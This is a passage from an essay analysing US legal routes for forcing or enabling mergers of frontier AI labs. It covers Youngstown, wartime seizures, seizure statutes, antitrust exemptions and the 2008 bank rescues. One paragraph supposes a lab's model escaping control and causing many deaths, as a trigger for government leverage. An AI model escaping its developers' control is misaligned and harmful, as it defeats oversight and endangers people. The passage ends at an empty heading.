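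Truman's lawyers relied on the Constitution rather than a statute. They argued that it gave the president enough power, as chief executive and commander in chief, to prevent a disaster for national defense. Two laws let a president seize factories under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. One was the DPA's requisition power, which has since lapsed. The lawyers dismissed it as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming."

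Justice Hugo Black rejected this argument in the opinion of the Court in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. The president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and Black found it in neither. He did not accept that command of the armed forces included taking private property to stop a labour dispute at home. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize property in such disputes and decided against it.

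### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now pay more attention to Jackson's *Youngstown* concurrence than to Black's opinion. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls it the "gold standard" for analysing executive power. Jackson thought a president's power depended on what Congress had done about the same subject, and he distinguished three situations.

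A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. He has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and a court will usually uphold him. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where he and Congress may share authority or it may be unclear who has it. The outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. His power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, because he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress cannot take away.

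Wilson's takeover of the railroads fits the strongest of Jackson's positions. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest, because Congress had already passed laws about seizing plants and settling strikes, and Truman had followed none of them. Justice Harold Burton also stressed in his *Youngstown* concurrence that Congress had provided other procedures, including those in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, under which Truman could have asked a court to delay the strike.

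Justice Jackson did not think the Korean War justified Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Congress had never declared the war, and Jackson was alarmed by the idea that a president could gain control over industry at home by sending troops abroad on his own authority. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the Army and Navy, but Jackson did not think this title gave him command of the country's factories.

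*Youngstown* does not rule out emergency seizures altogether. According to the encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and Justice William Douglas argued that a president always needs specific authority from a statute or the Constitution. The other four justices in the majority took a less strict view, and the three dissenters would have let Truman keep the mills.

Suppose a president now gave one lab's data centres to another. If he used the allocation power in the DPA, his lawyers would claim Jackson's strongest category, since Congress has let him distribute facilities. If he relied on the Constitution alone, they would have to argue that the case fell in Jackson's zone of twilight because Congress has never considered seizing AI labs. The lab would answer that Congress has considered seizing private plants in general, has attached conditions each time and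 has let the broadest power expire. A very similar argument beat Truman, and I expect it would win here unless judges believed that the emergency was real and days away.

### Seizures in the Second World War

Truman's lawyers could cite many precedents. Presidents seized private plants and other businesses several dozen times between 1941 and 1946. The dissent in *Youngstown* lists three seizures before Pearl Harbor, then the seizures of five more companies and the nation's coal mines before June 1943, when Congress passed a law expressly allowing the president to seize plants during labour disputes.

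Most seizures followed labour disputes because a strike could stop war production overnight. Some came after workers walked out, others after an employer refused to accept a ruling from the government's War Labor Board. A seizure let the government reopen the plant or impose the ruling, and officials could leave once the dispute was over. The government held North American Aviation's California plant in 1941 and the railroads from December 1943 for about three weeks each, but it held a small Illinois railroad, the Toledo, Peoria & Western, for more than three years.

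Very little changed inside the plants. Franklin Roosevelt typically instructed the Secretary of War to let the existing management carry on "to the maximum degree possible." This worked when managers cooperated, but Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, refused to leave his Chicago office in April 1944, and soldiers carried him out.

These cases show that a government can quickly take formal control of a business and keep it doing what it already does. They are much weaker evidence that it can make a business do something new. A merger of AI labs would require researchers to share their methods with former competitors and abandon their own projects, and Roosevelt's officers rarely had to ask for anything like that.

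Part of Jackson's 1952 opinion would help the government against a lab that sells to the military. As Roosevelt's attorney general, he had defended the seizure of North American Aviation, so he had to explain why the steel mills were different. One reason he gave was that North American had direct contracts to supply the government with defense goods, while nobody claimed that the steel companies did.

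### The seizure laws that remain

Several seizure laws are still in force, and unlike the DPA they do not need regular renewal. Wilson's railroad power survives as section 2644 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Control of transportation systems in time of war*. It covers only transportation, so it could not be used to seize a data centre. The other main candidates are section 4882 of title 10, *Industrial mobilization*, formerly section 2538; section 3816 of title 50, *Utilization of industry*; and section 606 of title 47, which covers communications.

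| Law | What triggers a seizure | What the president can take |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War or imminent war, and a company's refusal to fill an order properly | A plant that can make arms or "necessary supplies" for the armed forces, or that the government could readily convert |
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A company's failure to fill a national security order; no war needed | A "plant, mine, or other facility" |
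| 47 U.S.C. 606(c) | A proclaimed war, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency | Radio stations and certain navigational devices |
| 47 U.S.C. 606(d) | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Facilities for wire communication |

Section 4882 is probably the most useful of these to a president who wants chips. It has no spending limit and doesn't require him to notify Congress. He would have to argue that war with China was imminent, and judges would be reluctant to contradict him. It would be harder to establish that a data centre is a plant for "manufacturing" supplies. Government lawyers would argue that the military needs AI models and that data centres produce them. The owner would reply that Congress was writing about factories that make physical goods, and that renting out computing power is a service. The wording favors the owner, but the government's reading isn't absurd.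 A separate law covering factories that refuse Navy orders for ships or war material raises the same problem.

Section 3816 is the other law whose conditions Truman failed to meet in 1952. A data centre fits the term "other facility" better than "plant", and the president can use the law in peacetime. But he must first order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or for the old Atomic Energy Commission. A model built only for the Pentagon might qualify if Congress had funded it. General computing power for a national superintelligence project would have difficulty qualifying, because it is a service and its uses would not be exclusively military.

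The order would also be delayed, because for anything over $25 million the president must notify the Armed Services committees and wait for 60 days of continuous congressional session. If an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rents for two dollars an hour, $25 million pays for about 17,000 of them for a month, which is far too few for the scenarios. Either house can block the order by resolution during those 60 days, although the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot use one-house vetoes of this kind. The President in *AI 2027* could have met the deadline by giving notice in August, but the rival labs would then have had months to lobby against him.

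Congress treated steel differently from other industries. Under section 3816(h), the president can require every steel producer to reserve a share of its output for military orders, and he can immediately seize the plants of any producer that refuses. No equivalent provision covers chips or computing power. A short amendment could add one, and it would give a president a much stronger legal basis than any of the general language.

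Section 606 has attracted attention because its powers look broad. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls them "sweeping and perhaps troubling", and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has connected them with the debate over an internet "kill switch". The government took over the telegraph and telephone systems in 1918 under an earlier law, which later lapsed. Congress added wire facilities to section 606 in January 1942.

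A data centre depends on cables, so a president who had proclaimed a threat of war could plausibly close its outside connections or put them under a government department. That would stop a company from serving customers, but it would not obviously let him use the chips to train a model, because the law covers communication rather than computation. The radio provision is even less promising because, although computer chips emit electromagnetic radiation, the power to close or take over such devices applies only to those that could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles.

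An AI model fits all of these laws worse than a data centre does, because its weights are a file rather than a plant, a mine or a radio station. The government could argue that weights stored in a seized data centre are part of its equipment, like the tools in a factory. The lab would answer that the law provides for a fair rental, which assumes that the owner gets the property back. Officials can return a building when the emergency ends, but returning the weights does not restore what the lab has lost once a competitor has studied a copy.

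## Patent pools, synthetic rubber and antitrust exemptions

The US government has also persuaded competitors to share technology without seizing or merging them. Aircraft manufacturers pooled their patents in 1917, and from 1941 oil and tyre companies shared patents and know-how for making synthetic rubber. Competitors that work together this closely normally risk an antitrust suit, so both arrangements depended on the Justice Department's cooperation. A government that wanted the AI labs to pool chips or methods by agreement would face the same problem, and antitrust law is now stricter.

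### The aircraft patent pool

The Wright brothers' 1906 patent covered a way of balancing an aeroplane by twisting its wings. Judges interpreted it broadly enough to include the hinged flaps that Glenn Curtiss, a rival manufacturer, used instead. The Wright Company sued him in 1909 and won on appeal in 1914, but Curtiss kept building aircraft and had patents of his own, notably on seaplanes. By the end of 1916 the Wright patent belonged to a new company, Wright-Martin, which wanted other manufacturers to pay 5% of the price of every aircraft and at least $10,000 a year. Curtiss's company wanted royalties too.

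The Army and Navy bought most of the country's aircraft, so they would bear the cost of the patents. On March 4, 1917, a month before the United States entered World War I, Congress gave them $1 million to acquire the basic patents by purchase or by condemnation, a forced sale at a price set in court. A federal aeronautics committee then brokered a patent-pooling agreement, which the manufacturers signed on July 24.

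Members of the new Manufacturers Aircraft Association licensed their airplane patents to one another. Members paid $200 per aircraft: $135 to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association. Wright-Martin and Curtiss could each collect up to $2 million. Critics called this profiteering, and in 1918 the association halved the fee and the caps. The Attorney General had advised in October 1917 that the agreement was lawful.

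Despite his opinion, the Justice Department sued to break up the association in 1972, arguing that the companies had less reason to invent if their competitors could use every patent cheaply. The association dissolved under a settlement in 1975.

Ron Katznelson and John Howells dispute the usual account, in which the threat of condemnation broke a patent deadlock that was holding up production. They argue that the patents never delayed production and that the government used its position as the dominant buyer to pay inventors less. If they are right, the precedent is weaker for AI, because the government buys only a small share of what the frontier labs sell.

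The pool also faced an easier problem than an AI merger would. Patents are public, so a manufacturer that wanted to use the Wrights' invention needed only permission. AI labs keep their most valuable methods secret, so a licence would be of little use to a competitor unless the lab also disclosed the methods it covered.

### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off about 90% of America's natural rubber, and the country could make almost no synthetic rubber. On December 19, 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest tyre makers (Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and U.S. Rubber) agreed to share patents and technical information, including secrets. The Rubber Reserve Company, a federal corporation that had been stockpiling rubber, oversaw the agreement.

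Antitrust law helped open up synthetic rubber technology. Standard Oil controlled important American patent rights acquired through its dealings with the German company IG Farben. The Justice Department accused it of conspiring with IG Farben to restrain trade. In March 1942 Standard Oil settled, agreeing to license its synthetic rubber patents free of charge for the rest of the war. The same month, the companies developing synthetic rubber agreed on a common recipe for general-purpose rubber.

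The government spent about $700 million on 51 synthetic rubber plants, which private companies ran under contract. Firestone produced the first bale in April 1942, but the four tyre makers made only 2,241 tons that year. National output reached roughly 250,000 tons in 1943 and about 920,000 tons a year by 1945. Congress voted in 1953 to sell the plants, and tyre, oil and chemical companies bought most of them in 1955.

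The companies therefore needed about three months to agree on what to make and roughly two years to make it in quantity. The AI scenarios would be easier in one respect, because the data centres already exist. But a lab that hands its chips to a rival loses the means to make its own product. Nobody in 1941 had to give up a working factory to a competitor. The government paid for new ones, and the tyre makers badly needed the rubber.

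Wartime antitrust relief was also simpler than today's. In June 1942 Congress let the chairman of the War Production Board certify that a company's action was necessary for the war. The certificate protected the company from antitrust prosecution and private suits.

### What the antitrust laws forbid now

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between separate businesses that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 forbids monopolizing a market or conspiring to do so. Judges usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically, including price-fixing and most agreements between competitors to limit output. Anyone whose business or property suffers from a violation can sue for three times the damage.

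Mergers mainly come under section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914. It forbids a company to buy another's shares or assets if the purchase may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. A sale of data centres could therefore violate it even if the labs stayed separate.

Merger review has four stages:

1. The companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of any deal above a size threshold, currently about $134 million.
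2. They then usually wait 30 days before completing it, although the agencies can shorten the wait.
3. If either agency demands more documents, the companies must wait until they have supplied them and then normally for another 30 days. This often takes many months.
4. The agency lets the deal proceed, negotiates changes or sues. It has to persuade a judge to block the merger.

A president who wanted the labs to merge could get his own officials through all four stages in days, but he could not stop states or private parties from suing. In 1988 American Stores bought Lucky Stores, a competing supermarket chain, and the FTC approved the deal after the companies agreed to sell some stores. California sued the next day and won an order that kept the two businesses separate during the case. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *California v. American Stores* that states and private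 parties can ask a judge to break up a completed merger.

A rival that merely fears tougher competition has no antitrust claim against a merger, but a customer who faces higher prices may have one, and AI labs have millions of customers. States can also sue, but they don't always win. A group of them sued in 2019 to stop T-Mobile from merging with Sprint and lost in February 2020. The deal closed that April, two years after the companies announced it.

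Outright government ownership raises fewer antitrust problems than a forced merger, because the antitrust laws do not apply to the federal government and transfers to or from a federal agency are exempt from the notification rules. But if the government bought a lab and then sold it to OpenBrain, a state could still challenge the sale under section 7.

Compulsion also helps the companies. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competitors who obey a binding legal mandate are plainly not conspiring. The negotiated consolidation in *AI 2027* is riskier, because a plaintiff could portray it as a bargain among competitors that the government merely favored.

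### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Congress provided for bargains of this kind in section 708 of the DPA, 50 U.S.C. 4558. Unlike the Act's compulsory powers, section 708 is permanent, so it will remain in force even if Congress lets most of the Act lapse on December 11.

The president can sponsor a voluntary agreement himself or delegate the job to a Senate-confirmed official. The sponsor must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or to preparedness. A delegate must also consult the Attorney General and the FTC chairman at least ten days before consulting the companies, and must get the Attorney General's approval. The sponsor announces each meeting to develop the agreement at least seven days ahead, chairs it and keeps a full transcript.

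Before the agreement can take effect, the sponsor must certify in writing that it is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman, must also publish a finding that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement then lasts for up to five years, and the government can renew it.

Section 708 gives participants a defense against civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust laws and similar state laws, which makes it far more useful than a promise from the Justice Department. But a company has to prove it stayed within the agreement, and it loses the defense if the plaintiff shows the company meant to violate antitrust law. Section 708 also provides a defense against breach-of-contract suits if the company broke the contract mainly because it was carrying out the agreement in an emergency. A cloud company that moved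 chips from its customers to a national project would need that defense.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 during the pandemic, in what is probably the best guide to how long the process takes:

| 2020 | Step | Days since delegation |
|---|---|---|
| March 27 | President Trump delegates his section 708 powers for the pandemic | 0 |
| May 21 | FEMA holds a public meeting to develop the agreement | 55 |
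| August 17 | The agreement on making and distributing medical supplies takes effect | 143 |
| December | FEMA publishes the first detailed plan, for protective equipment | More than 250 |

FEMA took almost five months to put a framework in place. The statutory notice periods add up to less than three weeks, so most of that time went on drafting and consultation. A more frightened government could move faster, but FEMA was already responding to an obvious emergency, and the companies were only coordinating supplies of things like masks and gowns. In *AI 2027*, about five months pass between the transfer of compute and superintelligence.

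Companies that needed an answer sooner went to the Justice Department, which promised to review pandemic collaborations within seven days. On April 4 the department wrote to a group of medical distributors that it did not intend to challenge their joint work with FEMA. The letter stated only what federal enforcers planned to do, so a state or a customer could still have sued.

Section 708 would suit temporarily pooling compute fairly well. Since 1997, shipping companies have used an agreement under it to promise part of their fleets' capacity to the military, with the amount rising in stages as a crisis grows. Data centre owners could promise chips in much the same way.

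A full merger is much harder to fit under section 708. The companies' lawyers would argue that the defense covers any case under the antitrust laws, which include section 7 of the Clayton Act, so it must protect a merger that an approved agreement called for. A plaintiff would reply that the agreement expires after five years while a merger is permanent. The plaintiff would also ask how the Attorney General could find that no lesser arrangement would work, when the labs could have pooled their chips and stayed separate. The plaintiff has the stronger argument. A lab can also refuse to join, since section 708 gives the sponsor no power to compel it.

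In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) propose that the government use section 708 now to let AI labs share ways of reducing cyber and biological risks and agree on when not to deploy a model. They expect the legal definition of national defense to be broad enough to cover this, because it includes protecting critical infrastructure. They do not propose pooling chips or merging the labs.

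### Proposals to exempt the AI labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the labs to coordinate a slower pace of development and wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would not wait for a waiver. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

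*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers filed a class action on September 18 accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. They rely on executives' public statements rather than leaked documents, and they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The suit may fail, but the companies had to defend themselves within days of discussing cooperation in public.

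Felstead notes that a judge could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output and rule it automatically illegal. Arguing that the pause made people safer might not help the defendants. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves, claiming that such bidding endangered the public.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would change this by exempting two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or assistance to deal with listed AI security risks, including theft by China, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, provided they first told the Justice Department what the risk was and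 how far the restriction went.

A company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address such a risk. The Attorney General could still ask a judge to stop an arrangement likely to increase the risks overall. House members introduced a companion bill the same day. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that at one point this year senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill.

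The case for legislating rests mainly on delay and uncertainty. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by writers who advised the bill's sponsors, says that fear of antitrust liability has kept labs from even discussing how to counter Chinese copying of their models. Advisory opinions from the antitrust agencies often take months, and they don't stop private or state suits. The nearest precedent is a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, which Congress passed 20 months after the agencies issued guidance on the same subject.

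Federal officials have been hostile to a broader exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, but the administration has also called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

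Antitrust specialists are less hostile to cooperation, but most of those surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from Congress. Many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law already leaves the labs more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

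The specialists' objection is persuasive for routine exchanges of safety information, since guidance might well make the labs comfortable enough to share it. The objection is weaker for a joint slowdown, because guidance would leave the labs exposed to lawsuits like the September one.

Even if Congress passed the Schiff–Banks bill unchanged, it would give a merger very little antitrust protection. Its definition of "assistance" includes hardware and personnel, so one lab could lend another chips or researchers to fix a dangerous flaw. A bolder lawyer might argue that pooling all the chips reduces the risk of China building a dangerous AI. But the labs would have to prove that commercial advantage was at most an insubstantial part of their purpose, and the bill explicitly excludes attempts to monopolize a market from its protection for shared assistance.

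## Bank mergers and takeovers in 2008

During the 2008 financial crisis, federal officials brought about the sale or takeover of several of the largest American financial companies, often within days. They used no wartime powers, and in most cases the companies' boards consented. But the companies were in financial distress, and their usual alternative was bankruptcy.

| 2008 | Company | What happened | Speed |
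|---|---|---|---|
| March 16 | Bear Stearns | JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it with help from a federal loan | Three days after the first bankruptcy warning |
| September 6–7 | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Their regulator took control of both | 38 days after the law that created the regulator |
| September 14 | Merrill Lynch | Bank of America agreed to buy it | One day to agree, 109 more to close |
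| September 16 | AIG | The government lent it $85 billion and took a 79.9% stake | One day after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt |
| October 13 | Nine large banks | All accepted federal capital | Under three and a half hours |

### A weekend to sell Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was an investment bank that funded much of its business with very short-term loans. On the evening of Thursday, March 13, its lenders were pulling out and it expected to file for bankruptcy the next morning. Timothy Geithner, head of the New York branch of the central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), told the Senate that at 5 a.m. on Friday officials settled on an overnight loan to Bear through JPMorgan (Geithner 2008, *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures*). The Fed had authorised the loan for up to 28 days, but on Friday evening officials told Bear's chief executive to find a buyer before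 markets opened on Monday.

Only JPMorgan would consider a binding offer. On Sunday morning its executives began to worry about Bear's risks, so the Fed agreed in principle to lend $30 billion against Bear's assets. The two companies announced the sale that night, before Asian markets opened. They had written the agreement too quickly and needed another week to fix JPMorgan's guarantee of Bear's debts. In the final version, on March 24, Bear's shareholders got a higher price and JPMorgan agreed to take the first $1 billion of any losses on the assets backing the Fed's loan.

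The Fed relied on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which let it lend to almost any company in an emergency if the company couldn't borrow enough elsewhere. It had no power to order the sale and, according to Geithner, couldn't buy shares in either company. But it could decide which buyer would get its money, and Bear had no time to look for another buyer.

### Fannie Mae, AIG and the nine banks

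Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are shareholder-owned companies that Congress set up to support the mortgage market. On July 30 a new law created a regulator for them, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), and let the Treasury fund the two companies. FHFA put both into conservatorship on September 6 and announced it the next day. A conservator runs a troubled company in place of its directors, and the shareholders keep their shares but lose control. Both boards consented, according to FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships*. The companies had $5.4 trillion of debt and guaranteed securities, as much as the national debt held by the public, according to *Statement of FHFA Director James B. Lockhart at News Conference Announcing Conservatorship* (2008).

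FHFA still controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac 18 years later. *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (Mueller, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the administration would not loosen its control any time soon. A government that took over an AI lab in an emergency might find it just as hard to give up control.

The insurer AIG needed money the day after Lehman's bankruptcy. The Fed demanded 79.9% of the company in return for a loan, although it had taken no shares in Bear six months earlier. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing (2009), the committee's chairman recalled asking the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, whether he had $80 billion, and Bernanke answering, "Well, we have $800 billion."

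On October 3 Congress gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to stabilise the financial system. Nine days later Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson phoned the heads of nine institutions that together held about 75% of the assets of American-owned banks, and asked them to come to Washington the next day. The meeting began at 3:00 p.m., and by 6:25 p.m. all nine had signed agreements to accept a total of $125 billion, according to *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), a report by the bailout's special inspector general, SIGTARP.

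Paulson's draft talking points included a warning to any reluctant banker that "your regulator will require it anyway." Treasury staff had set aside nine offices so that the executives could phone their boards. One executive told SIGTARP he felt he had no choice, while another remembered colleagues calling the government's funds "cheap money." Both accounts could be true. The meeting is a poor guide to a merger because the terms were generous and the nine banks received government money while remaining competitors, apart from Merrill, which already had a buyer.

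### Merrill Lynch and the December warning

Bank of America's purchase of Merrill Lynch came closest to a forced merger, though the companies began it themselves. Merrill's chief executive expected his firm to be the next to fail after Lehman and approached Bank of America on September 13. Bernanke (2009) testified in *Acquisition of Merrill Lynch by Bank of America* that he had no role in arranging the deal and that the Fed promised no money for it. The Fed approved the purchase on November 26, and both companies' shareholders approved it on December 5.

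By December 14 Merrill's expected loss for the quarter had grown from $9 billion to about $12 billion. On December 17 Kenneth Lewis, who ran Bank of America, told Paulson that he was considering using a clause in the contract that let the bank withdraw after a "material adverse change" at Merrill. Officials asked him to wait. When he raised the clause again on December 21, Paulson warned him that the Fed could remove the bank's management and board if he used it.

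Lewis asked to "deescalate". The board decided the next day not to withdraw, and the merger closed on January 1, 2009. On January 16 the government announced another $20 billion for the bank and a plan to share losses on $118 billion of assets. The bank later decided it didn't need the loss-sharing plan.

The power Paulson mentioned belonged to the Fed, not to him. A banking statute, 12 U.S.C. 1818(e), lets the Fed remove the officers and directors of companies that own banks. In American Banker's *Paulson's Bluff*, the lawyer Oliver Ireland doubted that a Treasury Secretary could fire Lewis. The Fed would have struggled to remove him too. According to the FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions*, a regulator must prove three things: misconduct, a harmful effect or personal gain, and either dishonesty or wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

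Invoking a contract clause on the advice of lawyers would not fit that test well. The Fed's lawyers thought the clause clearly didn't apply, because the contract excluded losses from general market conditions, but the law article *Come Under the TARP* argues that Bank of America had a strong case for withdrawing. The Fed had also hardly ever used its power in this way. Lin and Menand (2022), in *The Banker Removal Power*, counted about seven Fed removal actions a year from 1989 to 2019, and 91% of the orders were against people who no longer worked at a bank. Only three of the actions concerned poor oversight or reckless management, and the Fed removed no top executive over the 2008 crisis.

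William Seidman, a former head of the federal deposit insurer, thought Paulson would have backed off if Lewis had refused, because his only real power over the banks was the money he could give them. That power probably best explains why the warning worked. An internal Fed email of December 20 recorded Bernanke's view that if the bank withdrew and then needed assistance, "management is gone." Lewis could have fought a removal order, but after a failed merger his bank might have needed a rescue from the same officials within days.

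### What the investigators found

The investigators agreed on the warning but not on who was behind it or how much it mattered. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, questioned Lewis under oath in February 2009, and *Bank of America* (Cuomo, 2009) reported Lewis's admission that the threat had changed his mind. According to the board's minutes, it was "not persuaded or influenced" by the threat, but the directors had good reason to want that on record because they had just accepted $15 billion of losses on their shareholders' behalf.

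Paulson told Cuomo's office that he had made the threat at Bernanke's request. In June Bernanke denied telling anyone to threaten the bank. In July Paulson testified that the words were his own, though he was confident they reflected the Fed's strong opinion (Paulson 2009, *Testimony by Henry M. Paulson*).

SIGTARP concluded that officials had pressed the bank to complete the purchase because they feared for the whole financial system. It found no sign that officials had told Lewis to hide Merrill's losses from shareholders. Lewis had given Cuomo's office the impression that they had, but he told SIGTARP that he had received no such instruction. He also said he had come to believe on his own that withdrawing would hurt his bank.

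In June 2009 Lewis complained to Congress that officials "gave that threat to a bank in good standing," according to the House Oversight Committee's *Bank of America/Federal Reserve Who Is Telling the Truth*. This part of the story is the most relevant to healthy AI labs because it shows that officials can pressure a company that isn't yet failing. But they were holding Lewis to a contract he had signed and his shareholders had approved. Nobody in 2008 forced two healthy companies to merge when neither wanted to.

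### Why the officials could move so fast

Most of the companies would have failed within days without a deal. Bear's cash ran down in less than a week, and Cuomo concluded that Merrill probably wouldn't have survived the week after its merger talks. To a board in that position, almost any terms the government offers look better than bankruptcy.

Officials also had regulatory powers they could use immediately. The Fed had to approve a bank's purchase of another financial company, and it gave JPMorgan several approvals during the weekend of the Bear Stearns deal. Regulators also had resolution powers over ordinary banks, which let them close a failing bank and sell it without its owners' consent. On September 25 they closed Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, and sold its banking business to JPMorgan the same day for $1.9 billion. This was the closest officials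 came in 2008 to taking a company from its owners and giving it to a competitor.

The government had no such power over Bear, Lehman or AIG. Paulson testified that it could have handled all three very differently with that power. It had to rely on loans instead, which the Fed could make without an appropriation from Congress.

Frontier labs fit these conditions badly. Investors are still funding OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google and Meta make large profits from their other businesses, so a lab that refused a merger would keep operating. No federal agency licenses AI labs, and none can dismiss their executives or appoint a conservator to run them. The closest thing to a regulator's power over a lab is probably the export power that the Commerce Department used on Anthropic in June, but that power does not let the department choose a company's managers or sell its assets.

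The money would also be harder to find. A 2010 law stopped the Fed from using section 13(3) to rescue a single company and requires its emergency programmes to be open to a broad group of borrowers. The same law extended resolution powers to large financial companies outside ordinary banking, but not to technology companies. A president who wanted to repeat the AIG rescue with an AI lab would have to get the money from Congress or find it in an existing budget.

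### If a lab ran out of money or caused a disaster

A lab's position could change quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and rented chips, and if investors lost confidence, either company might need a loan as badly as Merrill needed a buyer. The government could then offer money on condition that the lab merge with a competitor, and the board might well agree.

That would still probably take longer than it did in 2008. A lab's investors can't demand their money back overnight as Bear's lenders could, so a lab would usually see a cash shortage coming months ahead and have time to look for a private buyer. Such a shortage is also unlikely to coincide with the superintelligence scenarios, because investors are most likely to abandon the labs if AI disappoints them, and the government would then have less reason to want a crash programme.

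A catastrophic incident fits the scenarios better, because it could happen while progress was fast. Suppose a lab's model escaped and caused many deaths. Customers would leave, victims would sue and officials might order the lab to shut down its models. The government could offer protection from lawsuits, or permission to restart the models, if the lab agreed to merge. This could work within weeks, and it is the most plausible way for the 2008 pattern to recur.

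A disaster at one lab would leave its competitors healthy and perhaps stronger. In the 2008 mergers, sounder companies took over failing ones, so a competitor would probably absorb the damaged lab. The president in *AI 2027* needs five working companies to give up most of their chips at the same time. One company's disaster wouldn't make the other four dependent on him, unless he used it as grounds to shut down the whole industry.

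### Suing afterwards

Consent given under financial distress is still legally valid, at least when the government didn't cause the distress. Officials had no duty to lend to AIG, so they could attach harsh conditions to a loan. A lab would have a better claim of duress if officials unlawfully cut off its revenue and then offered to restore it in return for a merger.

AIG's board had consented to the government's terms, but a large shareholder sued anyway. Starr International, run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sought more than $20 billion for itself and other shareholders, according to *Starr International Company v. US* (2017). In 2015 the trial judge ruled that the Federal Reserve Act had not allowed the Fed to take the shares. He called this an illegal exaction, meaning that the government had obtained property in violation of a statute. But he awarded nothing, because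 without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have lost everything.

The appeals court threw out even that limited victory in 2017, reasoning that any claim over the shares belonged to AIG, so Starr could not bring it (Justia, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, 2017). AIG's board had refused to sue in 2013. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 26, 2018, nine and a half years after the rescue.

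Shareholders of Fannie and Freddie challenged a later decision by the conservator, FHFA, which agreed in August 2012 to let the Treasury take nearly all of the companies' future profits. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that this was within FHFA's powers as conservator. The 2008 law let FHFA use those powers in the public's interest as well as the companies', and it barred courts from interfering with them. The shareholders won a separate argument about the president's right to dismiss FHFA's director, but that didn't get them their profits back.

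Shareholders eventually won on a different claim. On July 24, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld an $812 million judgment for them, according to KTMC (2026), one of their law firms. FHFA had argued that *Collins* required the court to dismiss the case. A lawyer from BSF, another of the shareholders' firms, answered that *Collins* confirmed only FHFA's authority to take the profits and did not decide whether taking them had breached the shareholders' rights (BSF, 2026). By the time of the ruling, the shareholders had waited almost 14 years for the money, and FHFA still ran both companies.

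The owners did much worse in these cases than the steel companies, which sued immediately in 1952. AIG's board accepted the government's terms, so nobody in control of the company asked a court to stop the deal while there was still time.

A healthy lab that refused to merge would be in a much stronger position than AIG. It could seek an injunction immediately, and no judge could assume that its shares would have been worthless without the government. If its board gave in, though, the shareholders might face the same obstacle as Starr. The right to sue over the merger would normally belong to the lab, which its competitor would own once the merger closed.

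## A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic on paper

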